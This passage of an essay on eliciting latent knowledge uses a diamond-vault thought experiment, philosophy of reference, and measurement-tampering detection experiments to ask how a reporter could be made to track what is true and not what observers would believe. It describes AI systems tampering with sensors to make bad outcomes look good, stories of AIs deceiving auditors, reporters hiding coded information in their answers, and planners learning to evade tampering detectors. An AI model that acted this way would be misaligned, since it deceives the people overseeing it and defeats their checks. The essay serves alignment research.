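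If nothing is interfering and the camera shows a glittering stone on the pedestal, there is a diamond on the pedestal.

The clause is true only if a convincing fake counts as interference. Something in the predictor now has to fit the word "interfering" too. Let N = 1 when nothing is interfering, and let N* = 1 when the viewer sees no sign of interference.

| Scene | C | N | D | N* | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
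| Diamond safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Open theft | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Clumsy tampering | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Undetectable tampering | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A candidate X for "diamond" and a candidate M for "nothing is interfering" violate the clause if some scene has M = 1, C = 1 and X = 0. The pair (D, N) has no such scene, because N and C are both 1 only when the diamond is safe, and then D = 1. The pair (H, N*) has none either. In the doctored room N* and C are both 1, but H is also 1, because a viewer who sees a stone and nothing suspicious concludes that the diamond is there.

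H and N* would fit just as well in any other scenes, because a viewer who accepts the clause applies it to whatever footage arrives, so the viewer's conclusions always obey it. Whether D and N obey it depends on what actually happens in the scene. In the earlier scenes where the sun glared on the empty pedestal, nobody had touched the camera. If only deliberate acts count as interference, then N = 1, C = 1 and D = 0 in those scenes, so the correct interpretation breaks the clause, while H and N* still satisfy it.

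Even if the owner had somehow located N in the predictor, the clause wouldn't rule out H. In the doctored room N = 0, and the clause doesn't cover scenes with interference, so the pair (H, N) passes as well. Only the pair (D, N*) fails. To reject H, the owner would need a further belief about what happens during interference, for example that anyone who replaces the picture has usually taken the stone.

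Locating N would still be very valuable. Christiano and colleagues point out that evaluators who could ask whether the video shows what is really happening in the room could reject every plan for which the answer was no, without understanding how the tampering worked. But a reporter has to learn to answer this question, like any other, from training cases, and N and N* have the same value in all of those cases because any tampering in them is obvious.

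The clause is uninformative if "interference" means anything that makes the picture differ from reality. Under that definition, for a candidate X, nothing is interfering exactly when C = X. The clause then becomes "if C = X and C = 1, then X = 1", which is true whatever X stands for, even "today is Tuesday". To make the clause informative, the owner has to describe interference independently, by listing causes such as tape on the lens, cut cables, altered software and low sun through a skylight. This list has no obvious end. Its entries are also about lenses, cables and software, so someone would have to find those in the predictor, as with carbon.

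Researchers who study tampering experimentally have had similar trouble. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for an AI purposefully subverting several measurements at once to make a bad outcome look good, where the measurements are robust enough that they wouldn't all fail by chance. This definition excludes the glare, but it requires purpose, which may be no easier to find in a predictor than interference. In a follow-up post, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, the same group at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, acknowledges that it had found no precise definition that would settle whether a given dataset has the structure its methods need, and calls this the main weakness of the approach.

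### Chisholm's objection

Philosophers argued about the same proviso in the 1940s, when they debated whether statements about physical objects can be translated into statements about experience. C. I. Lewis held in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946) that statements about objects get their meaning from the experiences they lead us to expect. On his view, to say that there is a doorknob in front of me is partly to say that if I seem to reach for it, I will in all probability seem to feel it.

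Roderick Chisholm objected in *The Problem of Empiricism* (1948). His argument uses a simple rule of logic: if P entails R, then P together with any other statement S also entails R. In the vault, we can let the three statements be:

P: There is a diamond on the pedestal.

R: Someone who looks at the screen will seem to see a glittering stone.

S: Someone has taped a photograph of an empty pedestal over the lens.

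P and S can both be true while R is false, so together they don't entail R, and by the rule P alone doesn't either. Choosing a different experience for R doesn't help, because some fact about the surroundings or the observer could prevent that experience too. The stone might be in the dark, or the person looking at the screen might have a migraine.

Adding that conditions are normal doesn't fix the translation, because a condition such as "the lens is uncovered" is a statement about a physical object, and the translation was supposed to eliminate such statements. Translating it too gives something like "anyone who inspects the lens will seem to see bare glass". That holds only if the light is good and the inspector's eyes are working, which are also conditions on physical objects.

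C. I. Lewis replied in the same year that he had claimed only a probable connection. This answers the logical step, since the diamond's presence may make a glittering picture 99% likely, and its presence together with a covered lens may make the picture very unlikely, without contradiction. But it doesn't help the owner of the vault. If we replace "if nothing is interfering" with "probably", the clause says that when the camera shows a glittering stone, there is probably a diamond. D satisfies this if undetectable tampering is rare. H also satisfies it, with fewer exceptions, because the tampering that causes D's exceptions fools viewers.

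Chisholm was attacking a theory of what statements about objects mean, while the owner needs only a description that picks out the right variable, not a translation. His objection matters most if the fixed terms cover only sensor data and people's reports, because then all the other words could refer to the viewer's conclusions at once. An owner limited to those terms can say that no sign of interference appears on the screen, which is N*, but if Chisholm was right, can't say that nothing is interfering.

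### More cameras and sharper observers

The difference between N and N* depends on who is watching. An ordinary viewer notices tape on the lens. A video engineer might also notice that the same eight seconds of footage repeat, and a specialist in the camera's software might find a trace of an intruder in its log. Each has their own N*, and the better the observer, the fewer scenes have N = 0 and N* = 1.

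Labelled examples of tampering can't eliminate all of those scenes. Like labels from operators who plan their own tricks, they change which observer the reporter might simulate but don't rule out every such observer. Roger and colleagues leave examples of tampering out of their trusted data partly for this reason. Labelling them correctly would require a further measurement, such as a person's judgement, and the researchers want methods that work even if a plan can fool that measurement too.

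Extra cameras have a similar effect. Suppose the search considers 10,000 plans that interfere with the cameras, and each has a one in ten chance of fooling any given camera. With one camera, about 1,000 plans fool it. If the cameras fail independently, about 10 plans fool all three of three cameras. With six cameras, the expected number that fool them all is 0.01, so most likely none do.

Now suppose that one in a thousand of the interfering plans successfully attacks the computer that records all the cameras. That adds about ten undetectable plans, however many cameras the owner buys. Forecasts for these plans look perfect, so a search for good-looking forecasts can easily choose one. The owner could then put each camera on its own computer, but the cameras might still share another weakness, such as the power supply or the person watching the screens.

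These measures are still worth taking. An ordinary thief may have time for only one attempt and may not know about the second camera. Examples of obvious tampering rule out crude candidates for "diamond" such as C. If a plan hacks only one of two cameras, the pictures also disagree, so the owner knows that something has happened, though not which picture is true. Roger and colleagues base their most successful method on such disagreements, but they note that completely successful tampering leaves no trace.

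### A vault made of code

Roger and colleagues built the closest experimental counterpart to the SmartVault. Each example in their main dataset is a short Python program that creates a vault, which is a list containing an object called Diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" each run some code that may change the vault. The program then takes three measurements: whether the highest shine value in the vault is 5, whether the highest hardness value is 5, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". The correct answer is yes if the list still contains a Diamond object.

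The code can fake each measurement separately. Shiny glass passes the check for shine, a hard rock passes the check for hardness, and a line that overwrites the printing function can produce the word "Diamond" whatever the vault contains. In one example, the protector adds a hard rock and rewrites the other two checks, and the robber then removes the diamond. All three measurements are positive although the diamond is gone, which Roger and colleagues call a fake positive. In a real positive, they are all positive and the diamond is there.

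The researchers wrote 29 templates for easy actions, which never produce fake positives, and 76 for hard ones. The trusted set contains 5,000 programs made only from easy actions, half with the diamond still in the vault and half without it. The untrusted set contains 20,000 programs that use both kinds of action. Of these, 40% are real positives, 10% are fake positives, 35% have three negative measurements, and 15% have measurements that disagree. The methods under test receive each program, its measurements, and the set it belongs to, but not the correct answers for the untrusted set.

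Let A = 1 when all the measurements are positive. In the trusted set A = D, and in a fake positive A = 1 and D = 0. A corresponds to H for a viewer who believes the measurements whenever they agree. This viewer is much simpler than a person watching a video, so the experiment tests an easier version of the problem, in which the alternative to D is a short formula.

The other three datasets have the same structure. In one, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that has to make a certain profit, and judged what an auditor would find by visiting the bank's website, calling the bank and examining the transactions. Some of the fictional AIs try to deceive the auditor instead of making the money. In another, a model revises a text according to a list of conditions. The measurements check for three traits that the last condition would have introduced, though other conditions can introduce similar traits.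 The last dataset consists of programs with five to ten test cases each, and a fake positive is a faulty program that passes all its tests.

Each experiment starts with a language model trained to predict the measurements. This model corresponds to the vault's predictor. The scores below are AUROC scores, which give the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

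| Dataset | Training examples | Trusted | Fake positives | Model | Predicting single measurements | Predicting A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 25,000 | 20% | 8% | Codegen 350M | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Stories | 3,825 | 11% | 13% | Pythia 1.4B | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Text traits | 5,313 | 25% | 2% | MPT 7B | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Program tests | 113,560 | 10% | 4.5% | Codegen 2B | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The percentages are shares of all training examples. The paper's appendices give somewhat different prediction scores for the diamond and program datasets, but in both sets of figures the models predict the diamond measurements well and the program tests much less well.

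Four methods then try to distinguish real positives from fake ones. For the evidence probe (in full, "probing for evidence of tamper"), Roger and colleagues train a probe on the model's activations to separate examples whose measurements disagree from trusted examples, using no other data. They then apply the probe to examples whose measurements are all positive. If successful tampering produces activations similar to those of failed tampering, the probe will flag it.

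The dirtiness probe learns to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake positives differ more from the trusted examples than real positives do. The erasure probe first removes from the activations the direction that best distinguishes A = 1 from A = 0, then learns to predict the trusted labels from what remains. Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the model to predict A but hides the value of A for untrusted examples where A = 1. These examples include all the fake positives, so this training never rewards the model for answering "yes" when the diamond is gone.

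Each detection score is the chance that a method ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. "Baselines" are simpler methods, such as training only on the trusted set.

| Dataset | Evidence probe | Dirtiness probe | Erasure probe | Exclusion fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 0.93 | 0.91 | Better than baselines | 0.89 |
| Stories | Best of the four | Better than baselines | Better than baselines | Poor |
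| Text traits | Better than baselines | Better than baselines | No gain reported | No gain reported |
| Program tests | Worse than baselines | Worse than baselines | Worse than baselines | Worse than baselines |

With a score of 0.93, the evidence probe puts about 7 pairs in 100 in the wrong order. Roger and colleagues compare their methods with a probe trained on the correct answers. They describe the gap for the diamond dataset as large in one passage and small in another, so the scores are a better guide. They also tried to set a cut-off without correct answers, by fitting two bell curves to the scores and aiming to let through 5% of the fakes. The evidence probe let through 3.8% and the dirtiness probe 3.5%.

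These are good results for methods that never see a labelled example of successful tampering, but they don't show that the probes found D. The test set leaves out programs in which the diamond is still there but some measurement would have been positive without it, so a probe that responded to N would score about as well as one that responded to D. Roger and colleagues exclude these programs because a detector of either diamonds or tampering would help discourage tampering.

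The probes may also rely on something simpler than an understanding of the code. When Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and symbols, along with many common words, with random letters, the score for predicting A fell only from 0.96 to 0.94, and the detection scores were also similar. The researchers suggest that the models mostly used patterns that have little to do with what the model had learned about Python.

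A more specific limitation of the evidence probe is that it works only if tampering sometimes fails and leaves a recognisable trace when it does. In the text and program datasets, measurements can disagree for reasons other than tampering, such as a bug that affects only one test, so disagreement is weak evidence of tampering. Roger and colleagues think this makes those datasets less realistic, though they aren't sure that it explains the poor results. They also point out that the idea behind the probe can't distinguish between an AI protecting the sensors against someone else's attack and the attack succeeding, because in both cases somebody tried to tamper and there might have been evidence of it.

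### When the probe finds N*

One variant of the stories dataset directly tests whether a probe might learn N* instead of N. Roger and colleagues added a passage to each story stating whether the auditor's measurements would disagree and whether there would be evidence of tampering. This made the auditor's view very prominent in the text, and the evidence probe stopped working. They say that if a model naturally represents whether an overseer would find evidence of tampering, the probe may learn that instead of whether there is tampering.

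The probe could be detecting either tampering or evidence of tampering, because its training examples don't separate the two. Trusted examples contain neither, and examples with conflicting measurements contain both. A successful deception contains tampering without evidence, so the two interpretations give opposite answers there. The added passage is unrealistic, since real plans don't include what an auditor will notice, but a predictor that has to forecast what observers will see may compute this anyway.

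The failure also depended on how the researchers trained the detector. When they trained a new model to recognise evidence of tampering, instead of fitting a probe to the model that already predicted measurements, some versions scored between 0.90 and 0.95. Roger and colleagues presume that learning to predict measurements makes a model track whether anyone will find such evidence. If so, starting from the predictor can make the wrong answer easier to find, even though the predictor is what makes the problem look soluble.

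They are wary of asking a language model directly for a related reason. Asking would work on some of their datasets, and GPT-4's answers supply the correct labels for the stories. But they expect that in cases people can't understand, a model asked about the diamond will answer with what humans think. Models learn from human writing, which contains no examples of that question being answered with more than human understanding. The follow-up post adds that in models trained on human text, "what humans think" is very likely to be more prominent than what is true.

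### Later experiments

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, tried a method that doesn't depend on tampering leaving evidence. ACE trains two classifiers to give the right answers on the trusted set. It uses no measurements for the untrusted examples. Instead, it finds the untrusted examples on which the classifiers already disagree most and trains the classifiers to disagree more confidently on them. In these datasets the measurements are always positive when the true answer is yes, so ACE allows the classifiers to disagree in only one direction. The classifier that outputs "no" where the other outputs "yes" is the candidate for D.

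Averaged over eight runs, ACE scored within one percentage point of the evidence probe on the diamond dataset and much better than the baselines on the stories. The evidence probe was still the best method on both, scoring 0.985 on the diamond dataset and 0.961 on the stories. Daniels and colleagues cite lower scores for it from the earlier work, 0.95 and 0.86. They suspect that random variation in training the underlying predictor caused the difference, and they caution against comparing the two sets of results directly.

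ACE requires an assumption about how often the two classifiers should disagree. Daniels and colleagues set the minimum at 10%, roughly the share of fake positives in the untrusted data. This minimum helps exclude some human simulators. For example, an engineer who recognises half of the fakes would disagree with the measurements on only 5% of the examples, so the engineer's conclusions would fit the requirement less well than D does. With a minimum of 5%, both would fit. The owner of a real vault would therefore need to know roughly how often undetectable tampering occurs before using the method to find it. Daniels and colleagues propose a way to estimate the minimum from the loss on held-out data, but describe their rule for choosing it as somewhat ad hoc. They also warn that the classifiers may learn to disagree about something irrelevant.

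A broader approach is to flag cases where a model's internal activity looks unlike its activity on trusted data. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many such detectors on language models that had deliberately been given quirks. Some detectors worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. They conclude that these detectors may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and ways to evaluate them.

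The experiments by Roger and colleagues and by Daniels and colleagues use fixed examples, so no planner was looking for ways past the detector. In the SmartVault, the search would reject plans that the detector flagged and keep looking. One commenter on the follow-up post objected that penalising detected tampering trains an AI to avoid detection as well as tampering, and that a sufficiently capable AI would eventually learn to evade the detector. Someone replied that they hoped detection methods would keep working on extremely powerful models by using structure in the model's internal state. This would help only if the detector had found N in that state, since a planner searching for plans with N* = 1 is searching for exactly the plans that fool the viewer.

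## Adding that a diamond can be gone though no one can tell

An owner who found that the reporter had been answering with H would probably object that the description already ruled this out. According to clause 10, the diamond can be gone even though everything looks the same. The viewer's conclusion can't change while everything looks the same, so the obvious repair is to insist on clause 10.

The owner could require the reporter to affirm that a diamond can be gone though no one can tell, but this achieves almost nothing. The owner could instead require that the variable behind the reporter's answers be able to change while everything looks the same. This excludes H but still allows other wrong variables.

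### A sentence that everyone accepts

If the owner asks a human simulator whether the diamond could be gone even though the camera picture looks normal, it answers yes, because people would. It also answers that a thief could replace the camera feed and that a good enough forgery would fool anyone watching. When it then gets the case of the empty room with the doctored feed, it answers that the diamond is there. A person would give all of these answers too, and they are consistent with each other, as were the probabilities given by the viewer of the 1,000 scenes.

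Stronger wording doesn't help. The owner might add that a diamond is not an opinion about a diamond, or that "there" means really there, whatever anyone thinks. But people accept those sentences too. If only the terms for footage and reports have fixed meanings, "really" can stand for a person's conclusions, just as "carbon" could, and each added sentence is still true.

### Two worlds with the same training set

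When ARC (the Alignment Research Center) announced its prizes for ELK proposals, a commenter asked how a reporter could learn which question people were asking. The commenter imagined two worlds. In W1, people use "Is there a diamond in the room?" to ask whether there actually is one. In W2, they use the same words to ask whether they believe there is one. No one in either world knows how to construct a situation in which the two answers differ, so both worlds produce the same training set. The worlds differ only in their science fiction novels, which describe such situations and which the AI has also trained on. The commenter argued that if a solution has to answer the first question in W1 and the second in W2, the training loss needs a term that doesn't come from the training set.

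The commenter also suggested a compromise, a reporter that says "yes" only when the answer to both questions is yes. In W1 it would sometimes raise a false alarm, but it would never report a diamond that wasn't there, which would suit an owner who worries mainly about theft. In the doctored room D = 0 and H = 1, so the reporter would correctly say "no". But it has to compute D to do this, so it is no easier to obtain than a direct translator.

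The ARC participants in the thread wanted different answers in the two worlds and agreed that the loss would have to differ between them. One reply listed three possible sources of that difference. Consistency checks would give different results, because people can discuss cases where belief and fact differ, and describe how each relates to everything else, even if they can't produce such a case. Other questions might have different meanings in the two worlds, so that the simplest way of answering all of them would give the right reading of this one. Finally, people with AI assistants might become so well informed that their beliefs always matched the facts, though the reply expressed little optimism about this.

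A further reply said ARC generally assumes people can phrase a question so it has only one interpretation. It also assumes that the predictor "knows" which world it is in, since it can predict how people would answer hypothetical questions about diamonds and sensors. In W1, people would say that the two answers could in theory differ. ARC counts a proposal as broken only if it fails unambiguously, and a failure would be ambiguous if people couldn't say which of two things they had meant.

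Someone objected to using hypothetical questions. Suppose we tell a person that a hacker has made the camera show the diamond while the diamond is in the robber's pocket, and ask whether it is really in the room. The person says no. To predict that answer, the predictor only needs to model a person who accepts the premise and therefore believes that the diamond is in the pocket. It can do this without understanding that the question is about the diamond.

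The objection is sound, but the hypothetical question still achieves something. It involves both the viewer whom the hacker has fooled and the person who hears the story and answers it.

| What the question might mean | Answer in the imagined case |
|---|---|
| Is the diamond in the room? | No |
| Would the fooled viewer conclude that it is? | Yes |
| Does the person answering conclude that it is? | No |

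The answer "no" rules out the middle reading, so hypothetical questions can teach a reporter that people are not asking what someone watching the screen believes. They can't rule out the last reading, because the story has told the person answering everything that matters. The imagined theft is therefore one more training case where that person's conclusion matches what is true in the story, unlike the real doctored room, where nobody tells them the diamond is gone.

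The objector added that understanding a question means having a role that an answer could fill, and that a predictor built as a giant low-level net might have no such role for "where's the diamond?" This requirement seems too demanding. In the example of the net with a node for every point in space, no node stands for the diamond's location, but a simple loop through the points still finds it. The predictor can therefore contain the answer without having a role for it. Still, it follows from the objection that predicting human talk is weak evidence that the predictor connects the talk to the right part of its own state.

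### Just more theory

Philosophers had a similar argument about human language. In the late 1970s Hilary Putnam asked what could make an ideal scientific theory false, if the theory is consistent and agrees with every observation anyone will ever make. Every consistent theory has a model in the logician's sense, a collection of objects and relations that makes all the theory's sentences true. As in Newman's objection to Russell, if the world contains the right number of objects, we can pair them with those in the model and reinterpret the theory's words to match. The theory is then true of the world. Putnam concluded that it makes no sense to say an ideal theory could be false.

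A critic could object that such an arbitrary pairing is not what the words mean, since "diamond" refers to diamonds because diamonds cause people to use the word. Putnam answered that the critic has added another sentence to the theory, "words refer to what causes their use." Someone can reinterpret "refer" and "cause" along with the other words so that this sentence is true as well. Putnam called such additions "just more theory." The same reply applies to the owner who adds "really there" to the description.

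In his reply, *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), David Lewis accepted the mathematics. He also accepted that almost any theory can come out true if every word gets its meaning at once, only by fitting the total theory. His own method of definition avoids this because the old words keep their meanings. But he thought Putnam had misunderstood what a constraint on reference is. A causal constraint requires an interpretation to actually connect words to their causes, not just to make the sentence about causes true. Similarly, a bar's adults-only rule requires customers to be adults, not just to agree with the rule.

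This reply is good and fits clause 10 closely. The human simulator outputs that diamonds can vanish unnoticed, but the variable it reports can't vanish unnoticed. An owner who applies the clause as a condition can ignore that output and check how the variable behaves.

### What the condition excludes

Let o(s) be everything the viewer has to go on when the predictor is in state s, namely the first video, the plan and the forecast video. A variable X meets the condition if there are two states s and s′ with

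o(s) = o(s′) and X(s) ≠ X(s′).

H can't meet this condition, because H is a function of o. The better-informed simulators H₁ and H₂ also fail, because their imagined observers still have only the two videos and the plan to work from, however much science they know. D meets the condition if the predictor can represent two courses of events that produce the same footage but leave the diamond in different places. Nobody has to know which state has the diamond in it, which is a real advantage over the training labels.

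The test has to hold the plan fixed as well as the picture, because the viewer also reads the plan. Suppose one plan leaves the camera alone and another, in plain words, tells a robot arm to cover the lens with a photograph. The pictures could match while the viewer's verdicts differed, so H would pass a test that compared only pictures. With the videos and the plan both fixed, a predictor that samples a possible course of events can produce the pair of states the test needs. If the predictor always reaches the same state from the same inputs, the tester could instead compare plans that differ only in something no person would notice, such as one number in a long list of motor commands.

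The words "no one can tell" also need care, because if they cover only today's evidence, a prediction of somebody's opinion can still meet the condition. Let K be what the viewer would conclude after also watching next month's footage. Suppose two scenes look identical today, but in one of them the fake feed will fail on Thursday and show an empty pedestal. K differs between these scenes although today's evidence is the same, so K meets the condition. K is still wrong in a kind of case that ARC lists, where after some tampering no further sequence of actions reveals a problem, because the camera and actuators are no longer connected to the world and a simulation that convinces people has replaced them. Then K = 1 and D = 0 permanently. The owner can widen o to include later footage, but then also has to consider every other observer, such as a visitor whom a convincing fake would deceive.

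Several entrants for the prizes proposed excluding all opinions at once by requiring that the reporter not do anything like predicting people. The training method would penalise a reporter if its internal activity helped a second model predict what people will believe, or if a small change turned it into a good predictor of people. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a human simulator that has scrambled its own workings. It gives the same answers as before, but recovering a usable model of human behaviour from its internals is harder than learning one from scratch. The penalty would therefore miss it, though it is just as objectionable as any other human simulator.

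### Varying without tracking

A reporter can meet the condition without tracking anything in the vault. Some prize proposals rewarded a reporter if its answers were hard to predict, or if they changed when the predictor's state changed. As a counterexample, the Alignment Research Center gave a random-seed reporter, which picks one of the stories a person would consider possible and earns both rewards.

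Suppose 1,000 states of the predictor all produce the same footage, in which the picture flickers for a second during the night. A person who sees the flicker thinks there is a 30% chance of theft, and the diamond is in fact gone in 300 of the states. The random-seed reporter takes the last few digits of some internal number, which are unrelated to the theft, and turns them into a fraction between 0 and 1. If the fraction is below 0.3, it outputs a description in which the diamond is gone, and otherwise one in which the diamond is safe.

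| Reporter | "Gone" when the diamond is there (700 states) | "Gone" when the diamond is gone (300 states) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 0 | 300 |
| Human simulator giving the likelier answer | 0 | 0 |
| Random-seed reporter | About 210 | About 90 |

The direct translator and the random-seed reporter both answer "gone" about 300 times, so a reward for variety gives them similar scores. A reward for sensitivity may score the random-seed reporter higher, because changing a single digit can reverse its answer. The random-seed reporter also does no worse than H on the training cases, because people are confident in those cases and that leaves only one story to choose.

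Many of the prizewinning proposals tried to exclude this reporter by requiring answers to be useful. A second AI would use the answers for some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal activations, forecasting later footage or defending the sensors. The reporter would earn a reward if its answers helped. A random story about the diamond should help very little, particularly if the second AI has too little computing power to recover the seed from the story.

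But the reporter and the second AI can develop a code. In the simplest code, the choice of wording carries the information, so "the diamond is gone" could mean one thing about the activations and "the diamond has gone" another. Restricting the reporter to yes or no prevents this, and requiring its answers to be consistent makes it harder to encode information in answers to questions people have no idea about. The Alignment Research Center gave prizes to proposals that took such precautions, because defeating them requires the further pessimistic assumption that the reporter can efficiently hide information in its choice of a whole consistent story. The reporter can choose some parts of a story almost freely, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. A tester can avoid asking about the moon, but it's much harder to avoid asking about tampering. The footage often leaves open whether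 tampering has occurred, so the answer the owner most wants is also a convenient place to put the code.

Sam Marks won a prize for proposing a different requirement, that answers change only a little when the world changes only a little. Suppose a robber puts up a screen showing a film of the diamond, taking one second on the first attempt and half as long on each later one. On the tenth attempt, which takes about two thousandths of a second, the whole movement falls between two camera frames. A direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator reports a theft on each of the first nine and a safe diamond on the tenth. This exposes the viewer's blind spot, but the tester has to measure small changes in the predictor's state, which may not correspond to small changes in the vault. If the predictor stores its picture of the world as sentences,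 inserting the word "not" changes very little in storage but can change the description of the diamond from safe to gone.

### Which hidden differences concern diamonds

All of these repairs rely on a sign of the right kind of variation that people can check without knowing where the diamond is. The direct requirement would be that X changes when the diamond goes and stays the same when only the seed changes. In *ELK Thought Dump*, Abram Demski connects this to Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, in which someone knows a thing if it is true, they believe it, they would not believe it if it were false, and they would believe it if it were true.

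Demski reads "would" in terms of conditional probability. A predictor that has seen someone push the first domino in a row knows that the last will fall. It would still expect this if someone intervened to hold up the last domino, so reading "would" in terms of interventions would imply that it never knew. On the probability reading, Nozick's last two conditions require the reporter's answers to correlate with the truth. The random-seed reporter's answers don't. In the flicker example, the diamond is gone in 30% of the states where the reporter answers "gone" and in 30% of those where it answers "there".

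We can calculate those percentages because the example stipulates where the diamond is. The owner can calculate them only for the training cases. Demski therefore imagines a larger probability model that covers both the predictor's whole computation and the events people care about. Translating the predictor's state then means finding the probability that the diamond is there, given that computation. This clearly states what the owner wants to compute. But the larger model must already specify how diamonds fit into whatever unfamiliar picture of the world the predictor uses, so someone has to solve the translation problem before building it.

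One version uses the probabilities people would assign after reasoning perfectly about everything the predictor computed. Demski calls this a bit absurd, since it amounts to asking people to look inside the predictor and see what they can work out. But it has the merit that any better method people could come to trust would already have influenced their reasoning. This version is close to H*, the ideal verdict on s defined earlier, and the same work remains to be done.

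Some of that work concerns people as well as diamonds. A thief might replace the stone with another real diamond of the same cut, or grind a hundredth of a gram off its underside. Either change would be hidden, and physics alone doesn't determine whether "the diamond" is still there. Charlie Steiner, commenting on the first report from the Alignment Research Center, warned against treating sameness as a property of the diamond itself if it depends on how people define it. The problem gets worse when something searches for cases where the details of that definition matter, as the vault's planner might. Christiano and colleagues set such puzzles aside, and they are right to do so when the pedestal is empty. But a condition that excluded everything about human judgement would also exclude the judgements that decide what counts as the same stone.

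Lewis's own constraint is meant to choose among candidates without relying on human opinion. He held that some properties are more natural than others, meaning roughly that they mark real similarities and have shorter definitions in terms of the world's basic properties. On his view, a word refers to the candidate with the best combination of fit and naturalness. In physics, crystalline carbon can be defined fairly briefly, by the nuclei and how they bond in a repeating pattern. A definition of "such that a person who watched this footage would conclude that a diamond is there" has to describe eyes, brains, cameras and a good deal of learning. So "diamond" can refer to D even if H fits the description slightly better, and the random-seed variable falls far short of both. I think most readers would find this a convincing account of why people mean diamonds when they say "diamond", at least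 if they accept that some properties are more natural than others.

Lewis's measure is less useful for searching a predictor, where the owner can measure how complicated a function of the internal activations each candidate is. In some of ARC's hard cases, the translation from the predictor to human concepts is extremely complicated, while the human's own net is much simpler than the predictor's, so H may look like the more natural variable. To apply Lewis's measure instead, the owner would have to find out that one function represents carbon and the other represents somebody's verdict, and then compare carbon with verdicts. Lewis's account doesn't require anyone to find this out, because it lets facts about the world determine what a word refers to.

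### Cheap truth

One critic of ELK applies Putnam's argument directly to the reporter. If we treat the human answers as a set of sentences and the parts of the predictor as objects, training searches for a dictionary from words to objects that makes the sentences true. Many dictionaries would do this. A scrambled one might match "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs and still handle every logical consequence of the training answers correctly, though more data and a preference for simple dictionaries would probably rule it out.

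Other dictionaries are harder to expose. One matches each word to the predictor's own model of what people would say. Another is a procedure that works out what a person would answer, then constructs a new dictionary that makes the answer true. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem shows that any consistent set of sentences in standard first-order logic has an interpretation that makes them all true. The critic argues that a guarantee of honest translation would not be enough, because each of these reporters does translate from the predictor by some dictionary and reports the result unchanged.

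The argument shows that calling something a translation constrains it very little. It is weaker against using clause 10 as a condition. A procedure that always ends up with the person's answer will give the same answer whenever the footage and the plan are the same, whichever dictionary it invents along the way. The owner could also require a single dictionary for all questions and scenes. That would rule out inventing a new one each time, but H and the corresponding conclusions about carbon and robbers would still be allowed, because they form a stable dictionary.

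The critic proposes to train the reporter on answers from specialists in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the parts of a trained network function. The specialists would start by saying what small pieces of the predictor represent. The reporter would learn to extend their methods to larger pieces and eventually to the predictor's conclusions about the vault. The critic admits that the field has a long way to go and that a reporter would copy any systematic mistakes the specialists made.

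These labels are much better than a viewer's in one respect, because the specialist's verdict depends on s as well as on o. It can therefore change while the footage stays the same, for a reason related to what the predictor computes. But it is still a human verdict, so a reporter may learn to predict what specialists would say about a component and go wrong where their tools do. If the specialists mistook a component that represents the viewer's conclusion for one that represents the diamond, the reporter would repeat the mistake with more authority than before.

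The critic would reduce such mistakes by having the specialists follow each component from the time it first appears. "Neptune" refers to Neptune partly because astronomers gave the planet that name in 1846 and others learned it from them. In the same way, if trainers know that a predictor's training data is about to include diamonds for the first time, they can watch for the component that forms in response and track it as the predictor grows. This could help a great deal with a component for carbon that forms before the data includes any people. In the vault, though, diamonds and the people looking at them may first appear in the same videos. Specialists could not then tell from a record of when a component formed which of the two it had come to represent. They would usually find out with a causal test, changing the component and seeing what else in the predictor changes.

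## Requiring the diamond variable to be the cause of the appearances

According to clause 9 of the role description, the diamond explains why people and cameras see a diamond. This also suggests a causal test that the owner can impose on the predictor: "diamond" must stand for whatever normally causes the glitter, the camera image and the reports. It seems to be the strongest repair drawn from the description itself, because a viewer's conclusion comes after the image and so can't have caused it. The word "normally" allows for the occasional night when a thief's photograph produces the image instead.

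Like the condition drawn from clause 10, this one applies to how a variable behaves rather than what the reporter outputs. Engineers can test it by changing one variable inside the predictor and checking whether the forecast video changes.

### From the stone to the verdict

On an ordinary night, the causes come in this order:

diamond → light from the pedestal → charge on the camera's sensor → video → viewer's conclusion

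Changing the viewer's conclusion does not change the video, so H fails the condition. (If the viewer raises the alarm and guards run in, the conclusion causes some later footage, so the test should use footage from before anyone reacts.) But the light and the charge also cause the video, just as much as the diamond does.

Let L = 1 when the light entering the lens is indistinguishable from the light of an undisturbed view of the diamond, and let Q = 1 when the sensor holds the matching pattern of charge. Let E = 1 when the vault contains either the diamond or a convincing substitute (a fake stone, a screen or a doctored feed).

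| Scene | D | L | Q | E | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Open theft | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Photograph taped clumsily over the lens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect fake on the pedestal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Undetectable photograph over the lens | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Doctored feed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Training cases look like the first three rows, where all five variables agree. E has the same value as H in every row, but E is a fact about the vault and causes the picture. Excluding H because it comes too late to cause the picture therefore achieves little if E can take its place. The owner could also require that the variable be able to change while everything looks the same. This would exclude E, which is 1 whenever the picture is convincing, but not L, because the same footage can come from a diamond (L = 1) or a doctored feed (L = 0).

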